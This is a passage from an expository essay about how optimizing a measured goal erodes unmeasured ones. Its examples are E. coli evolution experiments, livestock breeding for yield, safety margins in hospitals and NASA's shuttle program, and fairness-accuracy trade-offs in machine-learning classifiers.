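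Whether the 70% gain used up slack depends on what the bacteria lost. Cooper (2014) recounts in *The Origins of Specialization* that early tests mostly showed improvements in other environments too. But by 20,000 generations, every population grew less well at high and low temperatures, and the bacteria seemed to have become worse at using many other foods. Because the same losses appeared in separate populations when adaptation was fastest, researchers concluded that selection for growth on glucose had caused them.

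That conclusion relied on a test of respiration, which measures chemical activity in the cells. When Leiby and Marx repeated the test, the evolved bacteria appeared to have become worse at using glucose, even though they had clearly improved on that food. Leiby and Marx therefore measured growth directly on a range of foods. The table counts the cases in which an evolved strain grew faster or slower than the ancestors on a given food. Mutators are strains with defects in DNA repair that can raise the mutation rate about a hundredfold.

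| | Faster, 20,000 generations | Slower, 20,000 generations | Faster, 50,000 generations | Slower, 50,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal mutation rate | 118 | 58 | 80 | 52 |
| Mutators | 47 | 41 | 39 | 115 |

If better growth on glucose required worse growth on other foods, strains with normal mutation rates should have grown worse on many of those foods too. Instead, their growth improved more often than it declined, even though Leiby and Marx had mostly chosen foods on which the old test showed declines. Improvements that help in any flask could explain some of these gains, and dying cells may have released other foods that their neighbors used.

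Temperature provided another clue. Mutations often make proteins less stable, and cooler conditions can offset this. At 30°C, mutators recovered the ability to grow in 35 of the 61 cases in which they had lost it at 37°C, compared with only 6 of 23 for strains with normal mutation rates.

Trade-offs still explain some losses. All 12 populations lost the ability to use the sugar ribose early on, and accumulated accidents are unlikely to have caused this so quickly. Leiby and Marx acknowledge that the cause of a loss can be identified for certain only by testing individual mutations separately. But their evidence suggests that most of the decline happened because selection no longer preserved abilities the bacteria weren't using.

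### Decay from neglect

An omitted good can therefore fall without the optimizer gaining anything. A kitchen manager who sells the dishwasher to pay for another cook sacrifices cleaning for meals. If the dishwasher instead breaks and the manager never has it repaired because the owner asks only about meals, cleaning suffers just as much, but the kitchen produces no more food. Neglect like this moves a system off the frontier and creates slack, which a sacrifice like the sale need not do.

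Stronger optimization pressure also need not speed up the losses caused by neglect. A larger asexual population improves faster at the task that selection rewards, but its unused abilities decay at the same rate as a smaller population's. If each of *N* organisms has *μ* new harmless mutations per generation, including those that damage only an unused ability, then *Nμ* appear in the population every generation. Each has a 1/*N* chance of spreading to everyone, so the population accumulates *μ* of them per generation, whatever its size.

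This also explains why the losses took decades to appear. Cooper puts the ancestors' mutation rate at about 0.001 per genome per generation, which would produce only about 50 mutations over 50,000 generations across roughly 4,000 genes. The highest mutator rate that Leiby and Marx cite, 0.06, would produce 3,000.

Neglect and sacrifice look alike because in both cases performance on the measured goal improves while something else gets worse. Researchers can tell them apart by restoring the lost ability and checking whether growth on glucose suffers. If it does, there was a trade-off between the two.

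Decay also takes much less to prevent than sacrifice. An omitted good is safe from sacrifice only if it counts for more than the optimizer would gain by giving it up. But selection can preserve an ability from decay even if losing it would reduce fitness by only a little more than 1/*N*ₑ, provided that mutations don't arise too quickly. One of the mutator strains avoided the general decline despite its high mutation rate. It had adapted to feed on the remains of dead cells, so it probably still needed many of the abilities that the others had stopped using.

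## Farm animals bred for yield

Chickens bred for meat in 2005 weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks as chickens from 1957. Dutch cows gave 79% more milk per lactation in 1996 than in 1950. Leg disease, heart failure and infertility became more common as breeders pursued these gains. Dairy breeders have added fertility and survival to their selection goals and now expect milk yields to keep rising, though more slowly, with little or no further loss of fertility. Selecting whole cages of laying hens as parents, instead of individual birds, reduced deaths and raised egg output.

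### How hard breeders select

Chance interferes less with breeding than with natural selection, and breeders know how strongly they select. In the standard formula, which Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, review, the gain in each generation is

gain = *i* × *ρ* × *σ*.

The intensity *i* is the optimization pressure, measured as the number of standard deviations by which the chosen parents' average score exceeds the flock's. Breeding from the best tenth of a large flock gives an *i* of about 1.75, and breeding from the best hundredth gives about 2.67. The accuracy *ρ* is the correlation between the animals' scores and their true genetic merit, and *σ* is the standard deviation of that merit.

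When breeders select for one trait, other traits that share genes with it change too. The genetic correlation measures this overlap. If it is 0.5, raising the selected trait by one genetic standard deviation should raise the other by half a genetic standard deviation.

### Chickens with weak legs and strained hearts

Researchers at the University of Alberta raised three strains of chicken on the same modern feed. The first had gone without selective breeding since 1957 and the second since 1978, while the third was a commercial strain from 2005. At 56 days, the birds weighed 905, 1,808 and 4,202 grams on average. Weight at that age had risen by about 3.4% a year up to 1978 and 3.2% a year afterwards, so progress had hardly slowed. The newest birds also used about a third less feed per gram gained, according to figures in *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude*, though the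 1957 birds wasted some of theirs.

Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, collected evidence on what else changed in animals bred for high yield. In one comparison, 9.7% of birds from a 1991 commercial strain died within 42 days, against 2.2% of birds from a 1957 line. A defect of the growing shinbone affected 47.5% of the 1991 birds and 1.2% of those from the 1957 line. The two lines came from different populations, so breeding for growth may not explain the whole difference.

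Fast-growing muscle needs a lot of oxygen, and the heart and lungs may not keep up. Ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, had been a disease of chickens at high altitude, but since about 1980 it has also appeared at sea level. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* cautions that rapid growth does not inevitably cause heart failure.

The harm also depends on which trait breeders select for. In another experiment that Rauw and colleagues describe, 28% of males from a line selected for body weight had severe shinbone defects, compared with 3% from a line selected for feed efficiency. Mortality was 7.4% in the first line and 2.0% in the second.

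Turkeys show how an optimizer can get past a limit that had protected an omitted good. Males became so heavy that they injured the hens when mating. Breeders would have had to stop there, because birds that can't mate leave no offspring, but artificial insemination let them keep selecting for weight. Heavy chickens also reproduce poorly, so farmers restrict the feed of the birds that produce meat chicks. *Role of nutritional and metabolic status on the pullet to hen transition* notes that this restriction has become more severe.

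Breeders now have little to gain from even faster growth. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* estimates that chickens growing at their apparent biological limit would reach a slaughter weight of 2.2 kilograms only 1.2 days sooner than today's, which take 34 or 35 days. They would need 8% less feed energy than today's chickens, while a slower-growing bird, bred for better welfare and reaching that weight at 56 days, would need 27% more. At this point, breeders clearly can't slow growth without using more feed.

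### An animal's limited resources

Rauw and colleagues explain many of these side effects by the way animals divide their resources. Reproductive success is the product of components, such as the number of litters and their size, that draw on the same limited resources. Suppose an animal has 10 units to divide between the two, and each unit adds one litter or one offspring per litter. Five of each gives 25 offspring, while two litters of eight give only 16. Natural selection therefore favors a balance, and breeding for litter size alone moves the animal away from it.

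Farm animals probably started with some slack. They no longer had to search for food or fight predators, so they could put the resources this saved into growth or milk. Once breeders have used up this slack, Rauw and colleagues expect the traits outside the breeding goal to lose resources first, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem predicts.

The history of dairy research fits this account. Studies using data from before 1970 found little or no connection between milk yield and fertility. After 1975, as yields rose, studies more often found that high-yielding cows were less fertile. High-yielding cows also draw more on their body fat in early lactation. On a five-point scale of fatness, cows giving over 12,000 kilograms of milk lost 0.64 points, while cows giving less than 6,000 lost 0.38.

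But farmers may wait longer before inseminating good milkers and give them more chances to conceive, which makes those cows look less fertile in the records. The evidence on disease is also mixed, since genes for high yield tend to go with more udder infections and leg problems but fewer ovarian cysts. Because nobody measures an animal's total resources, almost any result is consistent with the theory.

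### Adding fertility to the goal

Dutch milk yield per lactation rose from 4,029 kilograms in 1950 to 7,220 in 1996. In the studies that Rauw and colleagues review, milk yield in a cow's first lactation had a genetic correlation of 0.37 to 0.68 with the time she took to conceive again after calving. Selection experiments gave less consistent results. After 20 years of selection for milk in one herd, ten selected cows took an average of 217 days to conceive, compared with 74 for ten unselected cows. In a Jersey herd, the averages were closer, at 110 and 99 days, and a third experiment found no significant difference in the trend.

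American breeders rank dairy cattle with a selection index, a weighted sum of each animal's estimated genetic merit for several traits. The US Department of Agriculture's first index, in 1971, covered only milk and fat. The department added productive life, the time a cow stays in the herd, in 1994, and cow fertility in 2003. In *Selection on Net Merit to Improve Lifetime Profit*, VanRaden (2004) expected the 2003 revision to increase overall progress by 2%, worth $5 million a year nationally.

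The table uses the history in USDA (2025), the latest revision. Other traits in the index, such as udder health and feed use, make up the rest.

| Share of the index, % | 1971 | 1994 | 2003 | 2010 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk, fat and protein | 100 | 74 | 55 | 35 | 39 | 39 |
| Productive life and cow survival | 0 | 20 | 11 | 22 | 19 | 18 |
| Pregnancy and conception rates | 0 | 0 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 6 |

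These shares reflect how much each trait could contribute to profit. If the weights also account for how well breeders can predict each trait in young bulls, yield has 48% of the 2025 index and fertility about 4%. Fertility matters more than its own share suggests, because infertile cows leave the herd early, which shortens their productive lives.

USDA expects ten years of selection on the 2025 index to raise genetic merit for milk by 1,537 pounds per lactation and productive life by 7.7 months. Conception rates should rise by a little over 2 percentage points in both cows and heifers. Daughter pregnancy rate, which measures how quickly cows become pregnant, should fall by 0.2 points, adding less than a day to the time they take. Feeding and farm management will also affect the results, but under these forecasts breeding can raise milk yield while holding fertility roughly steady or improving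 it.

### The price in milk

A simple calculation shows why breeders could stop the decline without giving up most of their progress. Suppose milk yield and fertility have a genetic correlation of −0.5 and breeders can predict both equally well. If they give milk a weight of 1 and fertility a weight of *b*, the gains are proportional to

milk: (1 − *b*/2)/√(1 − *b* + *b*²)

fertility: (*b* − 1/2)/√(1 − *b* + *b*²).

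| Weight on fertility, *b* | Gain in milk | Gain in fertility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Holding fertility steady reduces the gain in milk by only 13%, while improving both traits equally halves it. If the correlation between the two traits is *r*, holding fertility steady leaves √(1 − *r*²) of the original gain, so the correlations that Rauw and colleagues report imply a reduction of 7% to 27%.

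Breeding for yield sacrifices more when breeders can't predict fertility well. For an example bull, USDA gives a reliability of 96% for milk but 79% for daughter pregnancy rate. Genomic selection, which predicts merit from an animal's DNA, can help with traits that are slow or difficult to measure. Rauw and colleagues warned in 1998 that DNA methods could make harmful side effects appear faster. Groen Kennisnet, a Dutch agricultural education site, instead credits genomic selection, introduced around 2010, with making balanced improvement easier. Both views make sense, because more accurate selection speeds up changes in the traits breeders select for and in any traits linked to them.

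Progress on the whole index is now fast enough that USDA assumes the average cow's genetic merit for lifetime profit rises by $120 a year. Yet breeders who follow the index give up about a fifth of the possible gain in milk fat in exchange for progress in all the other traits, including fertility. By USDA's formula, selecting for milk fat alone would raise it by about 174 pounds per lactation in a decade, compared with 137 under the index.

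Whether the improvement in both milk and fertility came from using slack depends on which cows we count as feasible. If we count only the animals already in the herd, each generation shifts the frontier by bringing new combinations of genes. If we count every combination that breeders could eventually produce from existing genes, the old herds were far inside the frontier. In either case, selecting more for one trait can slow improvement in the other, because breeders can choose only so many parents. A bull chosen for his daughters' fertility may take the place of one whose daughters would give more milk.

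The wider index still leaves out welfare for its own sake, as USDA states that it assigns animal welfare no monetary value. It estimates that a case of udder infection costs $98, which covers treatment, labor and lost milk but not the cow's pain. Selection on the index should still reduce these infections because they cost farmers money, but the index gives no weight to painful conditions that don't reduce profit. *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare* (van Marle-Köster and Visser, 2021) still finds that selection for output often harms animals' health and welfare, especially on intensive farms.

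### Choosing whole cages of hens

Hens in shared cages sometimes peck one another to death. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes a breeding experiment that began in 1982, in which each family of hens was housed together and selected or rejected as a group. The table compares the second generation with the sixth.

| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
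| Annual deaths | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived in the year | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen originally housed | 91 | 237 |

Longer survival accounts for most of the extra eggs. If hens had lived 348 days but still laid 0.52 eggs a day, they would have produced about 181 each. Most of the improvement in survival came surprisingly fast, by the third generation. By the sixth, deaths were about as rare as among unselected hens living alone. Because those hens didn't share cages, the comparison can't rule out that conditions in the shared cages also improved.

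Ellen and colleagues explain why choosing the best single hens can fail. A hen's genes affect her own output and that of her cagemates. In a cage of *n* hens, their total effect is

*D* + (*n* − 1)*S*,

where *D* is the effect on her own output and *S* is the effect on each cagemate.

Suppose an aggressive hen's genes add 10 eggs to her total but reduce the total of each of her four cagemates by 4. She looks like the best hen, so a breeder who judges hens individually will choose her. If every hen inherits those genes, each gains 10 eggs but loses 16 to the aggression of the others. Average output falls by 6 eggs per hen, even though the breeder selected for more eggs.

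When cagemates are unrelated, selecting single birds makes the whole flock worse if

Var(*D*) + (*n* − 1) × Cov(*D*, *S*) < 0.

The covariance is negative when hens that do well tend to harm others. Larger cages make failure more likely because each aggressive hen has more victims, unless she harms each one less. In a cage of relatives, an aggressive hen's cagemates tend to share her genes, so the damage lowers the family's total and the breeder rejects the whole family.

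*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes an experiment with Japanese quail that found the same problem. Selecting birds for the effect of their genes on their own weight raised mortality without increasing weight. Weight increased when selection also counted effects on cagemates.

The shared cages in Muir's experiment therefore had much slack, and selecting birds individually could have added more. As with the two farmers and their pesticides, each hen could gain by acting in ways that left the group worse off. Muir's method removed that advantage by making a hen's chance of breeding depend on how well her whole cage did.

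Group selection also has drawbacks. Choosing between families increases inbreeding, so breeders have to limit how closely related mates are. Breeding hens to tolerate crowded cages doesn't give them more space, so those that survive may still have poor lives. Muir does suggest that his hens no longer needed their beaks trimmed, which would spare them a painful procedure.

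## Safety margins under pressure for efficiency

Organizations that need to save money often run with fewer spare beds, spare days and duplicate checks. Most days this causes no harm, so it is hard to tell which margins prevent accidents and which are waste. In German hospitals, deaths among seriously ill patients began to rise only when a department reached about 92.5% of the occupancy of its busiest night. NASA had used up all the spare time in its schedule before it lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. But flying became both cheaper and far safer over several decades, partly because airlines could learn what was dangerous without waiting for crashes.

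### Three boundaries

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured daily work as a point moving inside three boundaries. The organization goes bankrupt if work crosses the first, staff have more work than they can bear if it crosses the second, and accidents happen if it crosses the third. Managers push work away from bankruptcy by cutting costs, and workers push it away from exhaustion by finding easier ways to do things. Both tend to move it towards accidents. Nobody has to plan this, because people constantly vary how they work and keep the variations that save money or effort.

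Managers can see costs in the accounts and workers know when they are tired, but neither can regularly measure how close they are to an accident. Cook and Rasmussen (2005), in *Going solid*, note that only accidents show unambiguously where the boundary of safe operation lies. Organizations therefore keep a margin by stopping short of where they think that boundary is. If staff go past this stopping point and nothing happens, the organization may come to accept working there as normal. A well-publicized accident usually makes it more cautious again.

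Backup protections make the danger harder to see. Suppose a factory runs a hazardous process ten times a day, with three independent safeguards that each fail once in 100 runs. All three fail together once in a million runs, or about every 270 years. If a manager drops one safeguard to save time, the factory can expect an accident about every three years, which is long enough for her to conclude that the safeguard was useless. If another department then drops a second one, the factory can expect an accident about every ten days.

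Rasmussen describes the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, Belgium, in similar terms. People in charge of the ship's design, cargo, passengers, timetable and docking had each tried to keep costs down, and none of them could see the combined effect of their choices.

Practice can also move away from the rules when nobody is short of money. Snook's *Friendly Fire* calls this practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure," and uses it to explain how American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Investigators spent almost two years on the case and found no culprit. Units that work apart can develop their own habits without harm, but those habits may clash once the units depend on each other.

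### The last spare minutes

A margin can vanish suddenly even if an organization uses up its spare capacity gradually. Suppose a clinic's only doctor can treat ten patients an hour on average. Patients arrive at random, and some take much longer than others. In the standard model, the chance of an arrival and the chance of the doctor finishing with a patient are each constant over time. Let *u* be her utilization, the share of the time she is busy, and *pₙ* the probability that *n* patients are in the clinic, including the one she is treating.

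1. Over a long period, the number of patients rises from *n* to *n* + 1 as often as it falls from *n* + 1 to *n*. If patients arrive at rate *λ* and she treats them at rate *μ*, then *λpₙ* = *μpₙ₊₁*.
2. Since *u* = *λ*/*μ*, it follows that *pₙ₊₁* = *upₙ*.
3. The probabilities add up to 1, so *pₙ* = (1 − *u*)*uⁿ*.
4. The average number of patients is the sum of *n* × *pₙ* over all *n*, which is *u*/(1 − *u*).

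| Utilization | Doctor's idle minutes per hour | Average number of patients in the clinic | Average time a patient spends there | Chance of ten or more patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12 | 4 | 30 minutes | 11% |
| 90% | 6 | 9 | 1 hour | 35% |
| 95% | 3 | 19 | 2 hours | 60% |
| 98% | 1.2 | 49 | 5 hours | 82% |

Cutting the doctor's idle time from 12 minutes an hour to 6 lets her treat one more patient an hour and adds half an hour to the average visit. Cutting it from 6 minutes to 3 lets her treat only one more patient every two hours and adds an hour to the average visit. If she is busy 98% of the time, the queue takes weeks to reach its long-run average, so a short trial would underestimate the delay.

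A clinic whose doctor is sometimes idle would gain nothing from more capacity if patients arrived at fixed times and each took exactly six minutes. The shadow price of capacity would then be zero. When patients arrive at random, more capacity shortens their waits, so it is valuable long before the doctor is busy all the time. Her idle time is slack only if nobody minds how long patients wait.

Better organization sometimes restores a margin without extra staff. Two doctors with separate queues, each busy 90% of the time, have 18 patients between them on average. If they share one queue, the average falls to about 9.5, because neither doctor sits idle while patients wait for the other. The doctors work as much as before, so the separate queues were a source of slack.

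### When a hospital fills up

Nuclear engineers say a boiler has "gone solid" when liquid water fills it. Without steam inside, it suddenly becomes hard to control. Cook and Rasmussen think something similar happens to hospitals with no empty beds. In one American hospital, a patient couldn't leave the operating room because the recovery room was full. A patient there needed an intensive-care bed, but the person in that bed was waiting for a place on an ordinary ward. The ward bed held a man who was ready to go home but waiting for a relative to collect him. An empty bed at any of these stages would have kept the relative's delay from affecting surgery.

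The hospital stayed this full for about five weeks. Staff in such a hospital may start to hide beds, such as by claiming an empty one is being cleaned. This gives their own unit a little room but makes the shortage worse for everyone else. The hospital's finances may improve, since it spreads its fixed costs over more patients.

Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes (2013), in *Stress on the Ward*, tested whether crowding kills patients. They used the records of 82,280 people admitted to 256 departments of 83 German hospitals in 2004 and 2005 with heart attacks, heart failure, strokes, pneumonia, bleeding in the gut or broken hips. They counted the patients in each department every midnight and followed each person for up to seven days. For each day, they used the highest occupancy the patient had experienced so far, because a mistake on a crowded night may kill someone several days later.

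The researchers adjusted for differences between departments and for each patient's age, sex, other illnesses and time of admission. They estimated that the relationship between occupancy and mortality changed at 92.5% occupancy, with a 95% confidence interval from 88.9% to 96.0%. Higher occupancy had no detectable effect on deaths until it passed that level, after which deaths rose steeply.

About 17% of the patients were in a department when its occupancy was above the threshold. Kuntz and colleagues estimate that 78 deaths would not have occurred if no department had exceeded the threshold. That is one in 55 of all deaths in the sample, but one in seven of the deaths among patients exposed to occupancy above the threshold.

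The percentages are relative to the number of patients on each department's busiest night, because the researchers didn't know how many beds were staffed. A ward with 40 beds that never held more than 36 patients would reach the threshold at about 33 patients, with seven beds empty. The result therefore doesn't show that a hospital is safe until 92.5% of its official beds are full.

Crowding could also look deadlier than it is if doctors free beds by sending the healthier patients home. Kuntz and colleagues adjusted for this in two ways, one of which assumed that every patient sent home would have survived the week, and found almost the same threshold both times. They could not rule out every other cause, such as an outbreak that fills a ward and also makes its patients sicker in ways the records miss. But a study of four hospitals listed by Stanford Health Care found a similar pattern. Having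 more patients per nurse was associated with more harm to patients at the one hospital that ran over capacity for much of the year, while the results at the other three varied and were mostly not significant.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *Researchers identify the safety ‘tipping point’ at which hospitals fail* (2014) points out that a hospital can look safe in its overall figures if it passes the threshold only occasionally. The German hospitals in the study averaged about 51 deaths each, and crowding accounted for fewer than one of these, too few for a manager to detect from her own hospital's totals.

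Adding 1% to the departments' capacity would save an estimated 22 lives a year, at a cost of €1.37 million per life saved. Bringing in the extra staff only on crowded days would cost 43% less. Sharing capacity between nearby hospitals would prevent about a third of the deaths from crowding, for the same reason that sharing a queue helps two doctors.

### The shuttle program before Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. During the launch, insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) finds that NASA's culture was as responsible for the accident as the foam, and traces how a decade of budget and schedule pressure had affected the program.

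The shuttle budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power in that decade, while NASA's overall budget lost 13%. The shuttle workforce, including contractors, fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. The early savings seem to have come mostly from slack. NASA cut operating costs by 21% between 1991 and 1994, and an outside review concluded that it had done so mainly by becoming more efficient.

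A NASA review then concluded that the program could lose another 5,900 people without becoming less safe. José Garcia, a senior engineer at the Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton in 1995 to object. Separate teams of government and contractor engineers had always checked each other's work, and Garcia feared that NASA would end this to save money. He admitted that the double check was expensive, but thought it was the main reason for the shuttle's success. NASA's leaders had not been able to tell in advance how many jobs they could cut safely, and by early 2000 they had decided that the cuts had gone too far.

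NASA's schedule tightened too. In 2001, NASA planned to launch a key section of the International Space Station on 19 February 2004. The date was realistic at the time, but by late summer 2002, after delays, NASA would have to launch ten flights in less than 16 months to meet it. NASA kept the date because it feared losing political support for the station. Every month, the managers of the shuttle and station programs told the head of NASA how many spare days they had left, typically using more than half of their slides to do so. To gain days, they planned work over holidays, did more tasks in parallel, and reduced or postponed some tests, but by December 2002 they had no spare days left.

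NASA tracked its schedule margin to the day but had nothing comparable for safety. The design rules did not allow the tank to shed foam, yet debris hit the shuttle on every flight. NASA at first treated this as a serious danger but gradually came to see it as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank that later damaged Columbia struck a booster rocket. Managers had classified every earlier foam loss they knew of from that part as an anomaly, but this time they only asked for a study of the cause. They set the study's deadline for after the next launch, then moved it to after Columbia's.

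The board cites the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term "normalization of deviance" for this habit of accepting what is not supposed to happen. Foam had come off that part of the tank on at least six earlier flights without causing a disaster, though NASA had missed two of these losses at the time. Six safe flights are weak evidence that losing foam is safe, because even if each loss had a one-in-seven chance of destroying the shuttle, the chance of getting through all six would be 40%.

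The board thinks cuts to the camera budget and team had also weakened NASA's ability to film launches. No camera showed clearly where the foam hit Columbia, and one was out of focus because nobody had maintained its lens properly. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers declined to get them. The program was mostly concerned about whether the foam strike would delay the next launch.

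The board is more cautious about whether this pressure caused the accident, saying only that the 2004 date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the foam. The tank had been shedding foam since the early 1980s, long before the cuts. The accident record also doesn't show that the cuts made the shuttle more dangerous. NASA lost Challenger on the 25th flight, in 1986, and then flew 87 missions before it lost Columbia. Two accidents are too few to detect even a doubling or halving of the risk.

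### Finding drift after the fact

Investigators who look for drift after an accident will nearly always find it. Rasmussen himself observes that workers practically never follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by obeying every rule. Investigators can therefore easily find someone who broke a rule by doing what everyone did. If nine in ten ferry crews skip a check that makes no difference to safety, about nine in ten ferry accidents will still happen to crews that skipped it.

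Some departures from procedure make work safer. Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015), in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, argue that when conditions are uncertain and goals conflict, work usually succeeds because people make everyday adjustments. Everyone would want a nurse to ignore a routine form when a patient stops breathing.

To show that drift causes accidents, researchers would have to compare organizations that drifted with ones that did not, including organizations that had no accident. The German study avoids this problem because it measured crowding the same way for patients who lived and those who died. For Columbia, the best reply to this objection is that Garcia and others gave warnings before the accident. But people also warn about disasters that never happen, and nobody has counted those warnings.

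### Why flying became cheaper and safer

Commercial aviation is a harder case for Rasmussen's model. Arnold Barnett, a professor at MIT, estimates that passengers worldwide had a 1 in 350,000 chance of dying each time they boarded a flight between 1968 and 1977. Between 2018 and 2022, the chance was 1 in 13.7 million, about 39 times lower. Flying also became much cheaper, and airlines competed fiercely on price. If pressure to cut costs always wore away safety, the death rate should have risen.

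This is partly because new technology shifted the frontier. Modern jet engines burn less fuel and fail less often than older ones, and simulators let pilots practice emergencies more cheaply and safely than in the air.

Airlines can also learn about danger without a crash. Many of them analyze data from ordinary flights to find problems such as approaches that were too fast or too steep. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, usually without being punished. Airlines worldwide make tens of millions of flights a year, so close calls are common enough to study. The shuttle had flown only 113 times by the time NASA lost Columbia, but debris had hit it every time, and the board found that NASA had not properly analyzed the trend in foam losses.

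Regulators keep airlines from cutting safety margins to compete. Rules on fuel reserves, maintenance and pilots' working hours apply to every airline, so one that obeys them doesn't lose business to one that takes more risks. Cook and Rasmussen give American commercial aviation as an example of a closely regulated industry. They say that the most reliable organizations have fairly fixed margins and a shared, accurate idea of how close they are to them. The space shuttle program largely set its own margins. The journalist Graham Warwick quoted a member of the Columbia accident board as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

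Airlines also have more to lose from a visible failure than the nursing homes that cut care under new owners, because passengers can choose another carrier after a crash.

Rasmussen suggests that working close to a boundary everyone can see may be safer than keeping a wide margin that shrinks unpredictably. He also warns that people often respond to a wider margin by taking more risks, and that safety campaigns work only while someone keeps up the pressure. If he is right, an organization that measures danger better can cut both costs and accidents, because it can tell which precautions are waste.

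Aviation's protections can still fail. American regulators let Boeing do much of the certification work on its own 737 MAX, whose flight-control software could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

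## Fairness and robustness against accuracy in machine learning

A classifier is a program that sorts people, images or other cases into categories. Machine-learning researchers can retrain one hundreds of times to see whether it could do better on two goals at once, which nobody can do with a hospital or a space program. Many researchers have assumed that a classifier must lose accuracy to treat groups of people more equally, or to be more robust, which means still giving the right answer after someone makes small changes to the input meant to fool it. Making classifiers fairer has often reduced their accuracy little or not at all. Making them more robust still reduces accuracy, though much less than it did in 2018, and nobody has proved that it must do so for real images.

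### Rival measures of fairness

The best-known impossibility proofs in this field show conflicts between measures of fairness, not between fairness and accuracy. They grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labeled high-risk. The company behind the score replied that defendants labeled high-risk were about equally likely to reoffend in both groups.

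Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why both findings can be true. Suppose a share *p* of a group reoffends. The score misses a share *m* of those people, so it correctly labels *p*(1 − *m*) of the group as high risk. If a share *v* of all high-risk labels are correct, there are (1 − *v*)/*v* false alarms for each correct label. Dividing by the share of the group that doesn't reoffend gives

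false-alarm rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*).

If two groups have the same *v* and *m* but different *p*, an imperfect score must have a different false-alarm rate for each group. The table shows this for two groups of 100 people.

| | Red group | Blue group |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend, labelled high risk | 40 | 16 |
| Reoffend, labelled low risk | 10 | 4 |
| Don't reoffend, labelled high risk | 10 | 4 |
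| Don't reoffend, labelled low risk | 40 | 76 |
| High-risk labels that are correct (*v*) | 80% | 80% |
| Reoffenders missed (*m*) | 20% | 20% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 5% |

A court could equalize the false-alarm rates by labelling 12 more harmless Blue defendants as high risk, but then only half of the high-risk labels in that group would be correct. Improving the score would do more good. If 45 of the 50 Red reoffenders and 18 of the 20 Blue ones were correctly labelled as high risk, with 5 false alarms in the Red group and 2 in the Blue group, the false-alarm rates would be 10% and 2.5%. The gap would halve, and accuracy would rise from 80% to 90% in the Red group and from 92% to 96% in the Blue group.

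Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that give a probability. They wanted a score of 30% to mean a 30% chance of reoffending in each group, reoffenders to have the same average score in both groups, and people who don't reoffend to have the same average score in both groups. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or both groups reoffend at the same rate, and it can approximately meet them only if the data come close to one of those cases. This is a true limit because the proof applies to any method of computing the score.

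In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova's formula implies that a score with the same *v* and *m* for both groups would have a false-alarm rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. These reoffending rates come from arrest records, so they may partly reflect whom the police choose to arrest.

### A frontier with equality as a good

Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, define the frontier between fairness and accuracy. They measure accuracy by the error rate in each of two groups and unfairness by the difference between those rates. An outcome is on the frontier if no feasible algorithm has lower error rates for both groups and a smaller difference between them.

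Suppose a hospital has clear scans of its Blue patients and blurred scans of its Red patients, and its diagnostic program can use each patient's group. The lowest achievable error rates are 10% for Blue patients and 20% for Red patients. The program can reach both at once, but can then narrow the gap only by making more mistakes about Blue patients. The frontier therefore runs from a Blue error rate of 10% to one of 20%, with the Red rate fixed at 20%. Equalizing the rates makes Blue patients worse off and no Red patient better off, so that point is on the frontier only for someone who values equality for its own sake. Anyone else would consider it waste. Clearer scans of Red patients would shift the frontier and help them without harming anyone.

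Inputs like these, which leave one group worse off than the other even under the algorithm that suits it best, are called "group-skewed." In the published version, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026) show that making an algorithm less accurate for both groups to make it fairer can be justified only when the inputs are group-skewed. When they aren't, banning the algorithm from using group identity or other informative inputs is also a mistake, even for a regulator who cares about fairness.

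### A hospital algorithm with room to improve

In *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested an algorithm that a large American hospital used to choose 3% of its patients for extra care. Using records for 48,784 patients, they counted the chronic illnesses that the chosen patients had in the following year, since a good algorithm should pick people who are seriously ill. They trained a replacement on half of the data to predict those illnesses, then compared the two algorithms on the other half. The table gives averages over seven random splits of the data.

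| Chronic illnesses per chosen patient | Hospital's algorithm | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 6.54 | 7.60 |
| White patients | 5.13 | 7.35 |
| Gap | 1.41 | 0.25 |

Under the hospital's algorithm, the Black patients chosen for extra care were sicker than the white patients chosen, which suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. The replacement algorithm chose sicker patients in both groups and removed most of the gap between them. Even allowing for chance, the data support a 64% cut in the gap with no loss of accuracy for either group.

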